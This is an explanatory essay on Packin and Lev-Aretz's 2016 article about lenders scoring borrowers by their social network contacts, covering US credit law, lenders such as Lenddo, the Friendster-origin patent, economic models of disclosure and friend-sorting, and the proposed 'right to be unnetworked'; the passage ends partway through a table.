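# Packin and Lev-Aretz on social credit and the right to be unnetworked

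## How lenders came to judge borrowers by their online contacts, up to 2016

Nizan Geslevich Packin and Yafit Lev-Aretz published the article *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked* in the Columbia Business Law Review in 2016. Geslevich Packin was then an assistant professor of law at the City University of New York and a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lev-Aretz was a fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute. The article is about social credit scoring, in which lenders use an applicant's online contacts and social activity to judge whether the applicant will repay a loan. They argue that lenders should generally not use this information, because doing so invades privacy, pushes people to sort their friends by financial standing, and gives applicants little chance to challenge the result. They propose a limited "right to be unnetworked",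 which would forbid the practice with a few exceptions.

The article calls the practice "social credit" and focuses on private lenders, many of them young internet firms. The term also refers to China's social credit system, a government program of records, blacklists and incentives, which Packin and Lev-Aretz mention only in a footnote.

### Credit scores and the laws that govern them

A credit score is a number that estimates how risky it would be to lend to someone at a given moment. A statistical formula produces it by weighting items in the person's financial record and comparing the result with the records of past borrowers. The company FICO devised its formula in the 1950s, and it became the US industry standard. By FICO's count, lenders used its scores in more than 90 percent of lending decisions in 2015. Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) apply the formula to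 the records they hold. Each uses its own variant, so one person can easily have conflicting scores. The exact formulas are trade secrets. The companies say secrecy keeps competitors from copying the formulas and applicants from gaming them. Critics reply that it also keeps consumers and regulators from finding mistakes.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates "consumer reporting agencies", firms that gather data about people and sell it for decisions such as lending. These agencies must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. Consumers may see their reports, dispute entries, ask for corrections, and add a note if a dispute isn't resolved. A 2003 amendment, the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, entitled consumers to a free report each year, added protections against fraud, and gave victims of identity theft a way to clear their records.

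The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from refusing credit, or setting worse terms, because of an applicant's race, color, sex, age, religion, national origin or marital status, or because the applicant receives public assistance.

An applicant's choice of friends is not on that list, but using it could still get a lender into legal trouble, as Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a consultancy on civil rights and technology, explained in The Atlantic's *Could a Bank Deny Your Loan Based on Your Facebook Friends?* (2015). The regulators who enforce the 1974 act hold that it covers disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group more heavily, whatever the intent. Friends tend to resemble each other in race and income, so Rieke expected a lawsuit against any American bank that scored people by their friends. The bank would then have to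 show that the score predicted repayment and that no less discriminatory method would work, and Rieke would not have been confident that it could show either.

It was less clear whether the 1970 act applied. A social network that sold data to lenders would look a lot like a credit bureau, but Congress wrote the law with bureaus in mind, and it fits poorly with a company that gets most of its data directly from its own users. When Mother Jones asked the Federal Trade Commission, which then oversaw compliance with the act, whether it covered lenders' use of social media, the agency declined to say, the magazine reported in its 2013 article *Your Deadbeat Facebook Friends Could Cost You a Loan*.

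### The people without scores

Conventional scoring works only for people with a record of borrowing and repaying. Students, recent immigrants, widows, the newly divorced and many poor people often have none, and without a score they struggle to get a mortgage or a car loan. Some turn to payday lenders, which charge high fees and set harsh terms. The difficulty these people had in getting credit was the best argument for trying new kinds of data, and Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz take it seriously.

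They cite a 2015 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. It counted about 26 million Americans as credit invisible, with no record at a credit bureau, and another 19.4 million as unscorable, with a record too thin or too old to produce a score. (The article also gives a figure of 67 million credit invisibles. Its source for that one is a survey of households with little or no use of banks, which is a different problem.)

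The Bureau has since corrected its numbers. Michelle Kambara and Cooper Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, found two errors in the original count for December 2010. The old data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the report wrongly counted them as invisible. The report had also counted people as having a credit record when their file showed only a lender's inquiry. The first error raised the count of invisible people by much more than the second lowered it. The newest estimates are for December 2020, when the unscored group numbered 25.4 million according to *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025) from AFSA, a trade association of lenders.

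| US adults | December 2010, as first published | December 2010, corrected | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 25.9 million (11.0%) | 13.5 million (5.8%) | 7.0 million (2.7%) |
| Record, but no score | 19.4 million (8.3%) | 29.7 million (12.7%) | 25.4 million (9.8%) |
| Scored record | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

For 2010, the correction barely changes the article's claim that nearly a fifth of Americans lacked a usable score. By 2020 the share was about one in eight. The correction has more effect on the make-up of the group, since most of these people have a file of some sort. A lender can start from that file, and another formula may be able to score a record that the usual one cannot.

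In 2015, FICO announced a score that drew on property records and on phone and utility bills. It reportedly expected the score to cover about 15 million of the 53 million people whom its traditional formula could not score. Rieke thought this approach more promising than scoring people by their friends. He pointed out that a person with no credit file whose friends are also poor gains little from a score built on those friends.

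### Lenddo, LendUp and Kreditech

The new data came mostly from marketplace lenders, online firms that connect borrowers with lenders or investors and often use their own scoring methods. They looked for anything that correlated with repayment. One founder said that people who type only in capitals, or only in lower case, are more likely to default. Established firms did similar things. One credit card issuer had noticed that customers who bought felt pads for their furniture were very likely to repay.

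Some lenders went further and judged borrowers by their friends, though they liked to present this as an old idea. Jeff Stewart, co-founder of the Hong Kong startup Lenddo, often quoted the banker J. P. Morgan, who testified in 1912 that the first thing in credit was character. Lenddo judged a borrower's character by their online contacts.

Applicants to Lenddo gave the firm access to their social media accounts. Lenddo analyzed the accounts and assigned each applicant a score, which determined whether the applicant got a loan and on what terms. If a borrower failed to pay, Lenddo could alert the borrower's friends, and their own Lenddo scores would fall. Mother Jones reported that the company also refused applicants who were Facebook friends with someone who had paid a Lenddo loan late. The score thus served as both a prediction about the borrower and a kind of collateral, since a default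 would hurt people the borrower knew. Lenddo made its loans in countries such as the Philippines and Colombia, outside the reach of American lending law. Stewart defended the method by arguing that bringing credit to people who would otherwise get none outweighed the risk of some wrong decisions.

LendUp, in San Francisco, combined credit bureau data with information from social networks. Applicants could decline to share their social network information, although sharing more improved their chances. LendUp looked at how many friends an applicant had and how often they interacted, and treated a busy social life as a sign of stability. It was judging the applicant's own habits and, unlike Lenddo, did not need to know whether the friends paid their bills.

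Kreditech, a German startup, vetted applications for very small loans using social and shopping data, and advertised a formula with 20,000 data points. According to Rieke, Kreditech and Lenddo did their credit scoring entirely outside the United States, partly because of the legal risk there and partly because they faced weaker competition from credit bureaus in other countries.

Most of the evidence on how well any of this worked came from the firms themselves, so it is hard to judge. A co-founder of Kabbage, which lends to small businesses, said in about 2013 that customers who linked their Facebook and Twitter accounts were 20 percent less likely to fall behind on their loans. That figure compares businesses that chose to link their accounts with those that did not. Better-run businesses may have been more willing to share, in which case the content of the accounts did not help predict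 who would repay.

By January 2015 Lenddo had stopped lending and was selling its scoring to banks, phone companies, dating sites and hiring managers. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz took this as a hint that the algorithm might be worth more than the loans. They saw other signs that the practice was spreading. The credit bureau Experian was preparing a program for business loans that would draw on Yelp, Facebook and Twitter, and FICO's chief executive said that the number of times the word "wasted" appears in someone's profile has some value in predicting repayment. Both signs are weaker than they sound, because Experian's program compared businesses with other businesses, and FICO ranked social media far behind a person's record of paying credit card bills.

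### The patent that Facebook bought

Packin and Lev-Aretz's most prominent example is US patent 9,100,400, *Authorization and authentication based on an individual's social network* (2015). They take it as a clear sign of Facebook's interest in social credit scoring, but the patent's history makes that doubtful.

The patent office granted the patent on August 4, 2015, which the article gives as the filing date. The application was filed on August 2, 2012, and continues an earlier one from July 22, 2004. The patent from the 2004 application, also titled *Authorization and authentication based on an individual's social network*, already contains the passage about loans. Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Your Facebook friends could be the ticket to your next loan*, traced it to Friendster, an early social network whose patents Facebook bought in 2010 for $40 million. The named inventor, Christopher Lunt,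 had been Friendster's vice president of engineering. The loan idea therefore predates Facebook's ownership of it by about six years.

Most of the patent describes how to block spam and offensive content, and a loan is the last of its four examples. The two independent claims, which define what the owner can stop others from doing, cover blocking content on its way to a user and contain no reference to credit.

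The loan example uses the same method as the spam filter. When someone applies for a loan, the lender asks the social network for a map of that person's connections and a "black list" of people the applicant has blocked. From these it derives a "gray list" of everyone directly connected to a blocked person. The lender then finds all the members the applicant can reach without passing through anyone on the gray list, perhaps up to some maximum distance. It averages their credit ratings, giving less weight to more distant contacts. The lender goes on with the application if the average meets a minimum and rejects it otherwise.

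The applicant's own credit rating plays no part in this test. Suppose an applicant has four direct friends, all with equal weight, whose scores are 720, 700, 580 and 560, and the lender's minimum is 650:

$$\frac{720+700+580+560}{4} = 640$$

The application fails. Now the applicant removes the friend who scores 560 and applies again:

$$\frac{720+700+580}{3} \approx 667$$

This time the application goes through, although the applicant's income, debts and payment history have not changed. If all four friends had still been counted, the last one would have needed a score of 600 for the applicant to pass. An applicant who understands the rule has a reason to drop that friend, and this temptation leads to much of the harm that Packin and Lev-Aretz fear.

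Rieke thought Facebook was very unlikely ever to run such a scheme. The company made its money from ads, which depended on people having many friends and posting freely, and a credit score based on friends would make users nervous about both.

### The retreat of February 2016

Events soon supported Rieke's view, at least in the United States. On February 24, 2016, the Wall Street Journal reported that lenders were giving up plans to judge people by their Facebook profiles. Lorenzetti (2016) summarized the reasons in *Lenders Are Dropping Plans to Judge You by Your Facebook Friends*. In May 2015, Facebook had restricted the data that outside companies could take from its members' accounts, which cut off the lenders' supply. The Federal Trade Commission had also hinted that it might treat a social network as a consumer reporting agency if lenders used the network's data to decide on loans.

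Some lenders had also lost faith in the data. deBanked's *No, Social Media isn't the New Credit Score*, a trade press account from the next day, compared the old claims with the new ones. Kabbage was the source of the 20 percent figure, but its chief executive now said of borrowers' social circles that "we haven't seen that as very valuable". The head of OnDeck, another online lender, had warned as early as 2014 that social media produces many false signals.

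LendUp said that its experiments with social data had succeeded, but that it kept such data out of its actual lending decisions because the method's legality was uncertain. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz report this in a footnote, while their main text still describes LendUp as a lender that combines social data with credit bureau data. Lenddo had stopped lending, so two of their leading examples had changed course before the article appeared.

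In a footnote, Packin and Lev-Aretz grant that some lenders doubt whether social media can be the only basis for judging a borrower, and they cite a 2015 study by Yanhao Wei and colleagues that found its effect on the accuracy of scores ambiguous. But they say that many businesses admit to using social information as an additional source, and that the harms are likely to follow even where it is not the main factor in the decision.

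This seems right for the friends whose data a lender examines, because the lender looks at their records whether the result counts for a tenth of the score or all of it. It is less convincing for the temptation to drop friends. In the example, removing one friend got the applicant a loan because the friends' average decided everything. If that average were a small part of a larger score, removing the same person would shift the total by a few points, and many people would probably keep the friend.

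## Why borrowers share their data, and who is harmed

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz predicted from economic theory that consumers would fall into four types. They had no study of borrowers that showed how many people would drop a friend to get a loan.

Type A consumers understand the bargain and refuse it because they value privacy or some principle more than a cheaper loan. They stay off social networks or decline to polish their profiles. The lender must then check them by slower and more expensive methods, and passes the cost on to them. Mostly the wealthy can afford this, and Packin and Lev-Aretz remark that such people have in effect bought a right to be unnetworked.

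Type B consumers want the best terms and manage their contacts to get them. They delete friends who might hurt their score and become careful about adding new ones. They may even avoid befriending such people offline.

Type C consumers fail to adapt, through passivity or misunderstanding. Some never joined a social network and don't realize that this now costs them money. Others keep adding friends, although they could clean up their friend lists with little effort.

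Type D consumers expect a bad score, so they leave social networks to hide their profiles. This backfires because people with good profiles show them, and the lender takes a missing profile as a bad sign. The lender may then rate the person who hides as a worse risk than they are.

Packin and Lev-Aretz draw evidence from other settings where strangers look people up online. In a 2013 survey of 381 college admissions officers, 31 percent had visited an applicant's social media page, and 30 percent had found something online that hurt an applicant's chances. In another survey, students said what they had done or planned to do to protect themselves: 26 percent named untagging themselves in photos, 22 percent changing the name people could search for, and 12 percent deleting accounts. Forty percent of job seekers said they had altered their social media presence. Insurers search for posts that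 contradict injury claims, and a Florida Bar committee decided that lawyers may advise clients to hide such posts before a lawsuit, provided they keep a record.

These examples show that people edit what strangers can see when something is at stake. But they edited their own names, photos and posts, and none of the figures include people who cut off a friend. Cutting off a friend is a bigger step, and the article's warning about segregation depends on people taking it.

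### Why silence becomes expensive

Three of the four types include people with no profile to show, and a lender can't easily tell someone who values privacy from someone with something to hide. This leads to unraveling, in which people with favorable information disclose it until withholding information looks bad.

Peppet (2011) explains the process in *Unraveling Privacy* with the example of a crate of oranges. The buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100 but can't open it before shipping. The seller may stay silent but faces stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so to get the full price. The buyer then assumes that any silent seller has 99 or fewer, so the seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to the seller with a single orange.

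Loans can work the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of a group of borrowers default 5 percent of the time and the other half 15 percent. A default loses the whole loan, and the lender has no other costs. If a share $d$ of the loans default, the lender breaks even at the interest rate $r$ for which

$$(1-d)(1+r)=1, \quad\text{so}\quad r=\frac{d}{1-d}$$

| Borrowers | Default rate | Break-even interest rate |
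|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 10% | 11.1% |
| Safer half, after they disclose and leave the pool | 5% | 5.3% |
| The rest | 15% | 17.6% |

The riskier half now pay 6.5 points more, although nothing about them has changed. They have lost a subsidy from the safer half. They would also lose it under any score that was more accurate, so this harm isn't specific to social data.

The harm to safe borrowers who would rather not open their accounts to a lender is more troubling. If a tenth of the safer half withhold their data, the whole group that withholds data defaults 14.1 percent of the time and pays 16.4 percent interest. On a one-year loan of $1,000, a safe borrower in that group pays about $111 more in interest than one who disclosed.

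Peppet concludes that giving people control over their data won't protect them, since a lender can simply ask them to share it. An executive of a firm that was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, made a similar point. He said he expected everyone to enroll because, once masses of people had opted in, opting out would draw more attention to a person than joining.

The buyer can count the oranges on delivery, but a lender can't verify a Facebook profile that way. If Type B consumers can clean up their profiles, a good profile proves less, and a lender has less reason to punish people who don't show one. Widespread curating of friends would therefore slow the unraveling, and the article doesn't address this.

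### The applicant agreed, but the friends did not

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz defend the exchange between applicant and lender on grounds of freedom of contract. Applicants fill in a form, look through the products and hand over their data for a clear reward, so they know more about the exchange than people whom advertisers track online. The authors compare these applicants to the 2.5 million drivers who had let the insurer Progressive record their driving in return for personalized rates.

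This is hard to reconcile with unraveling. The safe borrower in the example shares data partly to avoid a rate three times as high, so the borrower's agreement is weak evidence that they don't mind sharing.

Packin and Lev-Aretz's main privacy objection is that social credit harms the applicant's contacts, who never consented. They call this derivative privacy harm. It is worst when a lender asks for the applicant's login and can read what friends posted or wrote in private. Lenddo at one point searched messages for shared slang that suggested closeness.

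Other lenders look only at public posts, and people who post in public arguably accept the consequences. Packin and Lev-Aretz reply that a lender may keep a contact's data and use it when the contact applies for a loan, and that software can infer facts the contact never posted. They admit that the first point is an assumption, because lenders' practices were unclear.

They also draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should follow the norms of the setting where people shared it. Some norms concern what is appropriate to reveal in a setting, and others concern where the information may go next. Suppose someone tells friends online that they have lost their job. The friends may sympathize or pass on job leads. If a lender uses the post to set the interest rate on a friend's loan, it breaks both kinds of norm, even if the post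 was public.

The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz would have courts apply another test, asking how likely a piece of information was to spread beyond the people who first received it. Surprising or entertaining facts spread far, while complicated details rarely pass between people who barely know each other. Well-connected people, whom he calls supernodes, spread information furthest. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz say that a loan applicant acts as a supernode by passing friends' data to a lender, and that the friends would have a valid privacy claim because they could not have expected this. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz add that the early lenders sought out young people with many friends, who fit Strahilevitz's description.

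Packin and Lev-Aretz concede that the argument from Nissenbaum, which is based on surprise, would be "unpersuasive at best" if social credit scoring became common and people came to expect it. The argument from Strahilevitz has the same weakness, since a post is more likely to reach a lender once lenders routinely look. Both arguments would therefore weaken in the future that the authors most fear. The objection to Lenddo's penalties is stronger, because a friend whose score falls after someone else's default is harmed even if everyone expected it.

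### Sorting friends by credit risk

The article's broadest claim is that scoring people by their friends would divide society. People who want good scores would drop friends who had gone bankrupt, lost their jobs or lived in poor neighborhoods. They would also be careful about whom they follow, so an executive might avoid a visible link to a charity for poor families.

People on online networks tend to form ties with others like themselves, a pattern called homophily. But the networks also connect people who share a favorite game or band, and they help old classmates stay in touch after their incomes diverge. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz expect people to drop these mixed ties first. Offline friendships would also suffer, since people use social networks to keep up with friends they seldom see.

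People who lose such ties could lose social capital as well as company. Social capital is sociologists' term for the resources people draw from their relationships, and acquaintances outside one's own circle are an important source of news about jobs and other openings. The article cites research finding that large, varied networks help people get ahead, and an estimate that about half of parents' income advantage in the United States passes to their children. If poor people lost their better-off contacts, moving up would become even harder. The authors think people would give up these ties anyway, because the saving on a loan is easier to see than the value of an old acquaintance.

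People would also have to choose between holding on to their past and raising their score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes credit bureaus drop most bad entries after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. The European Union's top court recognized a "right to be forgotten" in 2014. Both rules let people leave their past behind if they wish. Under social credit scoring, anyone from a poor neighborhood would have a financial reason to cut ties with old friends, which Packin and Lev-Aretz call a "duty" to be forgotten.

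### What happens when people choose friends for their scores

Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) modeled this kind of behavior mathematically in *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*. They used no data on real borrowers, so their results show what follows from their assumptions.

Each person in the model has a level of creditworthiness. When two people meet, they become friends if they like each other enough to outweigh the gap between their levels. The model therefore assumes homophily. Two people at the same level always become friends when they meet, but the chance falls to 61 percent if their levels are one unit apart and 14 percent if they are two units apart.

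The lender has an imperfect reading of everyone's creditworthiness. Let $c$ be its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. If the lender also sees the readings for an applicant's $n$ friends, the precision of its estimate becomes

$$c+n\,\frac{c}{c+1}$$

Every friend's record adds some rough information about the applicant, because friends resemble each other. The records of friends of friends add less.

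Wei and colleagues then assume that people care about their scores. Everyone would like more creditworthy friends, but both people must agree to a friendship, and the more creditworthy person has a reason to refuse. People end up with fewer friends, who are more like themselves. If $s$ measures how choosy they are, with $s=1$ when nobody adapts, the average number of friends falls from $N$ to $N/\sqrt{s}$. Each remaining friend reveals more about the applicant and adds $cs/(c+s)$ to the precision.

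The score gets better or worse depending on which effect is larger. The table shows the result for made-up values, where people start with ten friends on average and $s=1.44$ once they become choosy.

| Individual records | Behavior | Average friends | Precision added per friend | Total precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ($c=1$) | Nobody adapts | 10 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Rough ($c=1$) | People are choosy | 8.3 | 0.59 | 5.9 |
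| Good ($c=4$) | Nobody adapts | 10 | 0.80 | 12.0 |
| Good ($c=4$) | People are choosy | 8.3 | 1.06 | 12.8 |

Choosiness makes the score slightly less accurate when individual records are of poor quality, and more accurate when they are of good quality. The model gives everyone records of the same quality, so applying this result to particular groups is speculative. Still, it suggests that these scores would lose the most accuracy for people with thin credit files, whom the lenders said they wanted to reach.

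Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz cite this work loosely. The ambiguity they mention in one footnote arises only after people change their friendships. In another footnote, they say that scores would become better predictors, which is true only under some conditions.

The model supports the direction of Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz's claim about segregation. When there are two classes of borrower and both need credit, the creditworthy turn away the less creditworthy, who also turn away some of each other, because a friend with a bad record strengthens the lender's suspicion that the applicant is a bad risk too. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz expected poor people to be left with only each other for company, but in the model they lose some of that company as well.

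The article quotes Wei and colleagues as saying that the size of the effect is unclear. In their main model, people learn each other's creditworthiness as soon as they meet, but real people rarely know their friends' credit scores and would have to guess from signs such as a lost job.

Exclusion might also do some good. Wei and colleagues consider a society that looks down on people with poor credit. Those people can work to improve their standing, and having creditworthy friends increases the benefit of that effort. In an example with four people who have poor credit, each has a 20 percent chance of becoming creditworthy if none of them are friends and a 50 percent chance if they all are. Both arrangements are stable. So the threat of losing friends can motivate people, but those who have already lost them try less hard. When people simply prefer friends like themselves, someone whose friends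 make little effort may also make less.

INFORMS's *No credit history?*, a press release from the journal's publisher, reports the cautious conclusion that, with suitable regulation, the gains in access to credit should outweigh the risks. It adds that lenders could limit the harm by giving an applicant's own conduct more weight than that of friends. The paper itself has a more reserved conclusion, that policymakers and researchers should examine how the gains and risks balance.

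### Scores that nobody can check

The last harms the article describes come from the algorithms. The data may contain errors or leave out people who live mostly offline. A program can infer a person's race from other facts without being told to, and lists of friends are especially revealing because friendships tend to follow racial lines. Packin and Lev-Aretz blame "unsupervised" learning for this, but a program that learns from repayment records is doing supervised learning, which carries the same danger. Because the formulas are secret, a rejected applicant has little to challenge.

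Much of this applies to ordinary credit scores too. A 2012 government study of 200,000 credit files found that one in five consumers would probably see a score meaningfully different from the one a lender would use.

The secrecy also creates a problem for the segregation argument. Packin and Lev-Aretz say that consumers can't clearly tell which actions would raise their scores, but the argument requires Type B consumers to know which friends to drop. Perhaps people would act on rumor and drop friends who seemed poor, possibly without raising their scores.

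### Does the data predict repayment?

In their American Banker op-ed *Don't Let Facebook Likes Sway Credit Decisions*, Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz argue that a score's accuracy alone couldn't justify these harms. Accuracy still matters because it determines how much borrowers and lenders would lose if the practice ended.

The most direct evidence, now old, comes from *Who cares about your Facebook friends?* (De Cnudde, Moeyersoms and colleagues, 2015), which tested Facebook data on 4,985 small loans in the Philippines. Data on friends who interacted with the borrower predicted creditworthiness better than data on all the borrower's friends, and the borrower's interests, such as the pages they liked, predicted it better than either. A model that used only interests did not do significantly worse than one that used all the data, including friends. The journal version, *What does your Facebook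 profile reveal about your creditworthiness?* (2019), reports the same ranking. On this evidence, a lender could ignore friends' data and lose little accuracy, although it would still be looking through the applicant's social media.

Phone records may also help. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Björkegren and Grissen in which patterns in anonymized call records predicted whether borrowers in a Latin American sample repaid small loans.

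*DefaultGNN* (2026) added risk scores to a rating agency's existing model, basing them on which firms buy from and sell to each other. In a simulation of loan approvals, the share of companies that qualified rose from 51.6 to 58.5 percent, and the share of sole proprietors from 36.1 to 47.2 percent. The default rate among approved companies stayed at 0.41 percent, and among sole proprietors it fell from 0.14 to 0.11 percent. This is good evidence that a network can reveal risks that ordinary records miss. But the result can't be applied to a borrower's Facebook friends, because a customer who stops paying can directly damage a supplier's finances, and most friendships have no such link.

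## The proposed right and its exceptions

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz wanted to limit these harms without cutting off a new source of loans for people without a credit score. Before proposing a ban, they considered two milder remedies, disclosure and discrimination law, and rejected both.

### Why disclosure and discrimination law fall short

A disclosure rule would make lenders reveal which online sources they search, and what they found there if it affected the decision. American financial regulation has relied on disclosure since the Great Depression, but Packin and Lev-Aretz think the 2008 crisis exposed its limits. Some financial products are so complex that even the firms describing them don't fully understand them. Research on mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and mutual funds has found that long disclosure documents do little to help people choose, because people have limited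 attention or can't follow the material. A secret formula that learns from data would be even harder to explain.

Disclosure could also make the sorting of friends worse, although Packin and Lev-Aretz don't raise this. An applicant who learned who had lowered their score could correct a mistake, but would also know which contacts to drop.

The second remedy is to rely on the disparate impact doctrine. Packin and Lev-Aretz point out that ordinary credit scores already differ by race. A 2007 Federal Reserve report found that Black and Hispanic people had lower average scores than white and Asian people, yet the doctrine had not led to reform of the system as a whole. They add that proving bias would require the source code, the programmers' logs and the algorithm itself, which lenders protect as trade secrets.

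Packin and Lev-Aretz overstate this last difficulty. A disparate impact claim concerns results, so a plaintiff can start from statistics on who got loans. The article's own footnotes cite a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that allows such claims in housing cases without evidence of intent. The footnotes also describe a lawsuit over the insurer Allstate's use of credit scores, which plaintiffs said had harmed about five million Black and Hispanic customers. The settlement let the plaintiffs' experts critique and refine future scoring models.

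A better reason to look beyond the disparate impact doctrine is that it would not address most of the harms. A lender could read friends' private messages, and give applicants a reason to drop friends, without burdening any protected group more than another. The doctrine has also weakened. Under a federal rule in force since July 2026, the 1974 lending law does not cover disparate impact at all, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer advocacy group NCLC.

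### What the ban covers

The "right to be unnetworked" would prohibit lenders from obtaining or using social information to judge a person's creditworthiness unless an exception applies. The ban would hold whether or not the person objects. The name adapts the "right to be let alone", which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended in an 1890 article on privacy. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz present the proposal as a first attempt and expect others to refine its exceptions.

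They define social information as information or data, in any form, that comes from a social network or the consumer and relates to one of three things:

- the consumer's past, present or future social ties, whether physical, virtual or interactive
- the social activities that digital platforms provide to the consumer
- payments for a platform's premium services, such as a LinkedIn Premium account

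Derivative social information is the same kind of data about the consumer's contacts, and comes from a social network or from the contacts themselves.

Packin and Lev-Aretz seem to have adapted the Fair Credit Reporting Act's definition of medical information, keeping its structure but replacing health care with social life. That definition covers a person's health, the provision of health care and payment for it, which would explain the otherwise odd item about payments.

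The definition is quite broad. A tie can be one-sided, as when someone follows an account, and the other party can be a company, so the definition probably covers page likes as well as friendships. It seems to miss a phone company's call records, which show whom a person talks to but come from neither a social network nor the consumer. It also leaves out data from sales and financial transactions in which a social network is the intermediary. Lenders could still use data on how people type or whether they buy felt pads.

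A lender doesn't break the rule by receiving social information that it never asked for, whether from the applicant, a credit bureau or anyone else. But it may use that information only under one of the five exceptions:

1. **Guaranties.** A lender may consider the personal ties that lead someone to guarantee another person's loan.
2. **Legal compliance.** It may obtain and use social information to comply with federal, state or local law.
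3. **Special programs.** It may do so to decide who qualifies for a credit program for "unscored" consumers. A written plan must identify the people whom the program is meant to benefit and set out its procedures and criteria.
4. **Fraud.** It may do so as far as necessary to prevent or detect fraud, and might have to demonstrate the need.
5. **The consumer's request.** It may use the information if the consumer makes a formal, detailed request that it do so to accommodate their particular circumstances, and if it documents the request.

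A request may help the applicant but can't hurt them. Suppose a lender would ordinarily charge someone 12 percent, and the person asks it to consider their social media. The lender may offer 9 percent if the profile suggests a lower risk, but must still offer 12 percent if it suggests a higher one.

Even under the five exceptions, a lender may never analyze, use or store derivative social information independently of the applicant's own social information.

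The proposal doesn't name an enforcer or set a penalty. This matters because a lender with a secret algorithm could hide its use of banned data as easily as it could hide discrimination. The ban on obtaining the data makes violations easier to detect, since an inspector can check what a lender's app collects without understanding its algorithm.

### Medical and genetic information

Social data may well predict repayment, so Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz need to show that society sometimes forbids a financially useful practice for other reasons. Their main example, the law on medical information, is also the model for their proposal.

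Congress restricted lenders' use of medical information in 2003, and regulators then wrote exceptions. The current text, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Obtaining or using medical information in connection with a determination of eligibility*, has the same basic ban and the same treatment of unsolicited data as the proposal. It also has close counterparts to the proposal's exceptions for legal compliance, written programs, fraud and a documented request. Packin and Lev-Aretz compare their guaranty exception to a medical one that lets lenders check whether a customer is legally able to sign a contract.

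The rule forbids lenders from acting on some useful facts. In one of its examples, a mortgage applicant who meets all the usual requirements mentions a potentially fatal disease. The lender may not refuse the loan for that reason, even though the disease could affect repayment.

But the medical rule has a broad exception that the proposal lacks. A lender may consider medical debts, disability income and similar financial facts if it treats them no worse than comparable facts unrelated to health. For example, it may refuse someone for an overdue hospital bill if it would also refuse them for an overdue store bill. Lenders therefore keep most of the ordinary evidence about a borrower's finances. A friend's poor credit is useful to a lender only for what it suggests about the applicant, so the social ban would remove more of what lenders want from the data. The article doesn't discuss this difference.

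Packin and Lev-Aretz also cite FICO's 2014 decision to give unpaid medical bills less weight than other unpaid bills in its next score, though they acknowledge that a bill is different from a diagnosis. This is a poor example of giving up useful information. CFPB (2025) explained that scoring companies had cut back on medical debt because they recognized its limited usefulness. *The Latest on Keeping Medical Debt Out of Credit Reports*, a legal update from September 2026, likewise says that studies have repeatedly found little or no predictive value in it.

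The Bureau tried to go further in January 2025 with a rule to keep medical debt off credit reports and stop lenders from considering it. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on July 11, 2025, at the joint request of the plaintiffs and the Bureau. The reason, according to the CFPB's *Prohibition on Creditors and Consumer Reporting Agencies Concerning Medical Information (Regulation V)* (2025), is that the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets lenders consider medical debts as long as the record doesn't reveal the provider or the type of care. So the older rule, with its exception for financial facts, still applies in 2026. Fifteen states keep medical debt off credit reports under their own laws, according to NCLC's *What CFPB's Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong*, but the Bureau has since argued that federal law generally overrides state laws on credit reporting.

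The restriction on diagnoses has lasted because Congress wrote it, while the ban on medical debt fell because the agency had gone beyond the statute. Adopting the right to be unnetworked would probably also require an act of Congress, one that bans the use of social information.

The other main precedent is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts the use of genetic information in health insurance and employment. Genes can help predict illness, and therefore an insurer's costs. The act also protects family medical history, which the article doesn't mention. This makes it a closer parallel than it first appears, because it stops insurers and employers from judging people by facts about their relatives. But people can't change their relatives' medical histories to get a better price, as they can by dropping friends. The act therefore supports the argument about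 fairness and privacy more than the one about segregation.

The article's examples about body weight are weaker. An airline in Samoa did charge passengers by weight, but a failed 2008 Mississippi bill that would have forbidden restaurants to serve obese people had little to do with the cost of serving them.

### Would refusing still cost money?

The journalist Wendy Grossman heard Packin and Lev-Aretz present a draft at a New York Law School conference in March 2016. In *Don't stand so close to me*, Grossman (2016) liked the idea, though many details were still open. She argued that people had not posted on social networks with credit scoring in mind, so lenders were putting the data to a new use. She also compared the right to the Fifth Amendment, which lets Americans refuse to testify against themselves, and thought it should extend to refusing a lender her Facebook password.

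The comparison raises a difficulty for the proposal, because a jury in an American criminal trial may not treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. Loan applicants would need similar protection. Packin and Lev-Aretz had noted in American Banker the Federal Trade Commission's observation that social scoring could penalize people who avoid social networks. They say in a footnote that the request exception avoids this problem because it is narrow and sets no new baseline, and because lenders draw no negative inference about people who don't make a request.

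However, a lender can charge borrowers more for withholding their profiles without drawing an inference about any of them. In the earlier illustration of unraveling, half the borrowers default 5 percent of the time and the other half 15 percent. Suppose safe borrowers who ask the lender to look at their profiles get the 5.3 percent interest rate that covers their risk. Everyone else pays the standard rate, which rises as safe borrowers leave the group paying it.

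| Share of safe borrowers who ask | Standard rate for everyone else | What a safe borrower saves by asking, on $1,000 for a year |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 11.1% | $58 |
| 10% | 11.4% | $62 |
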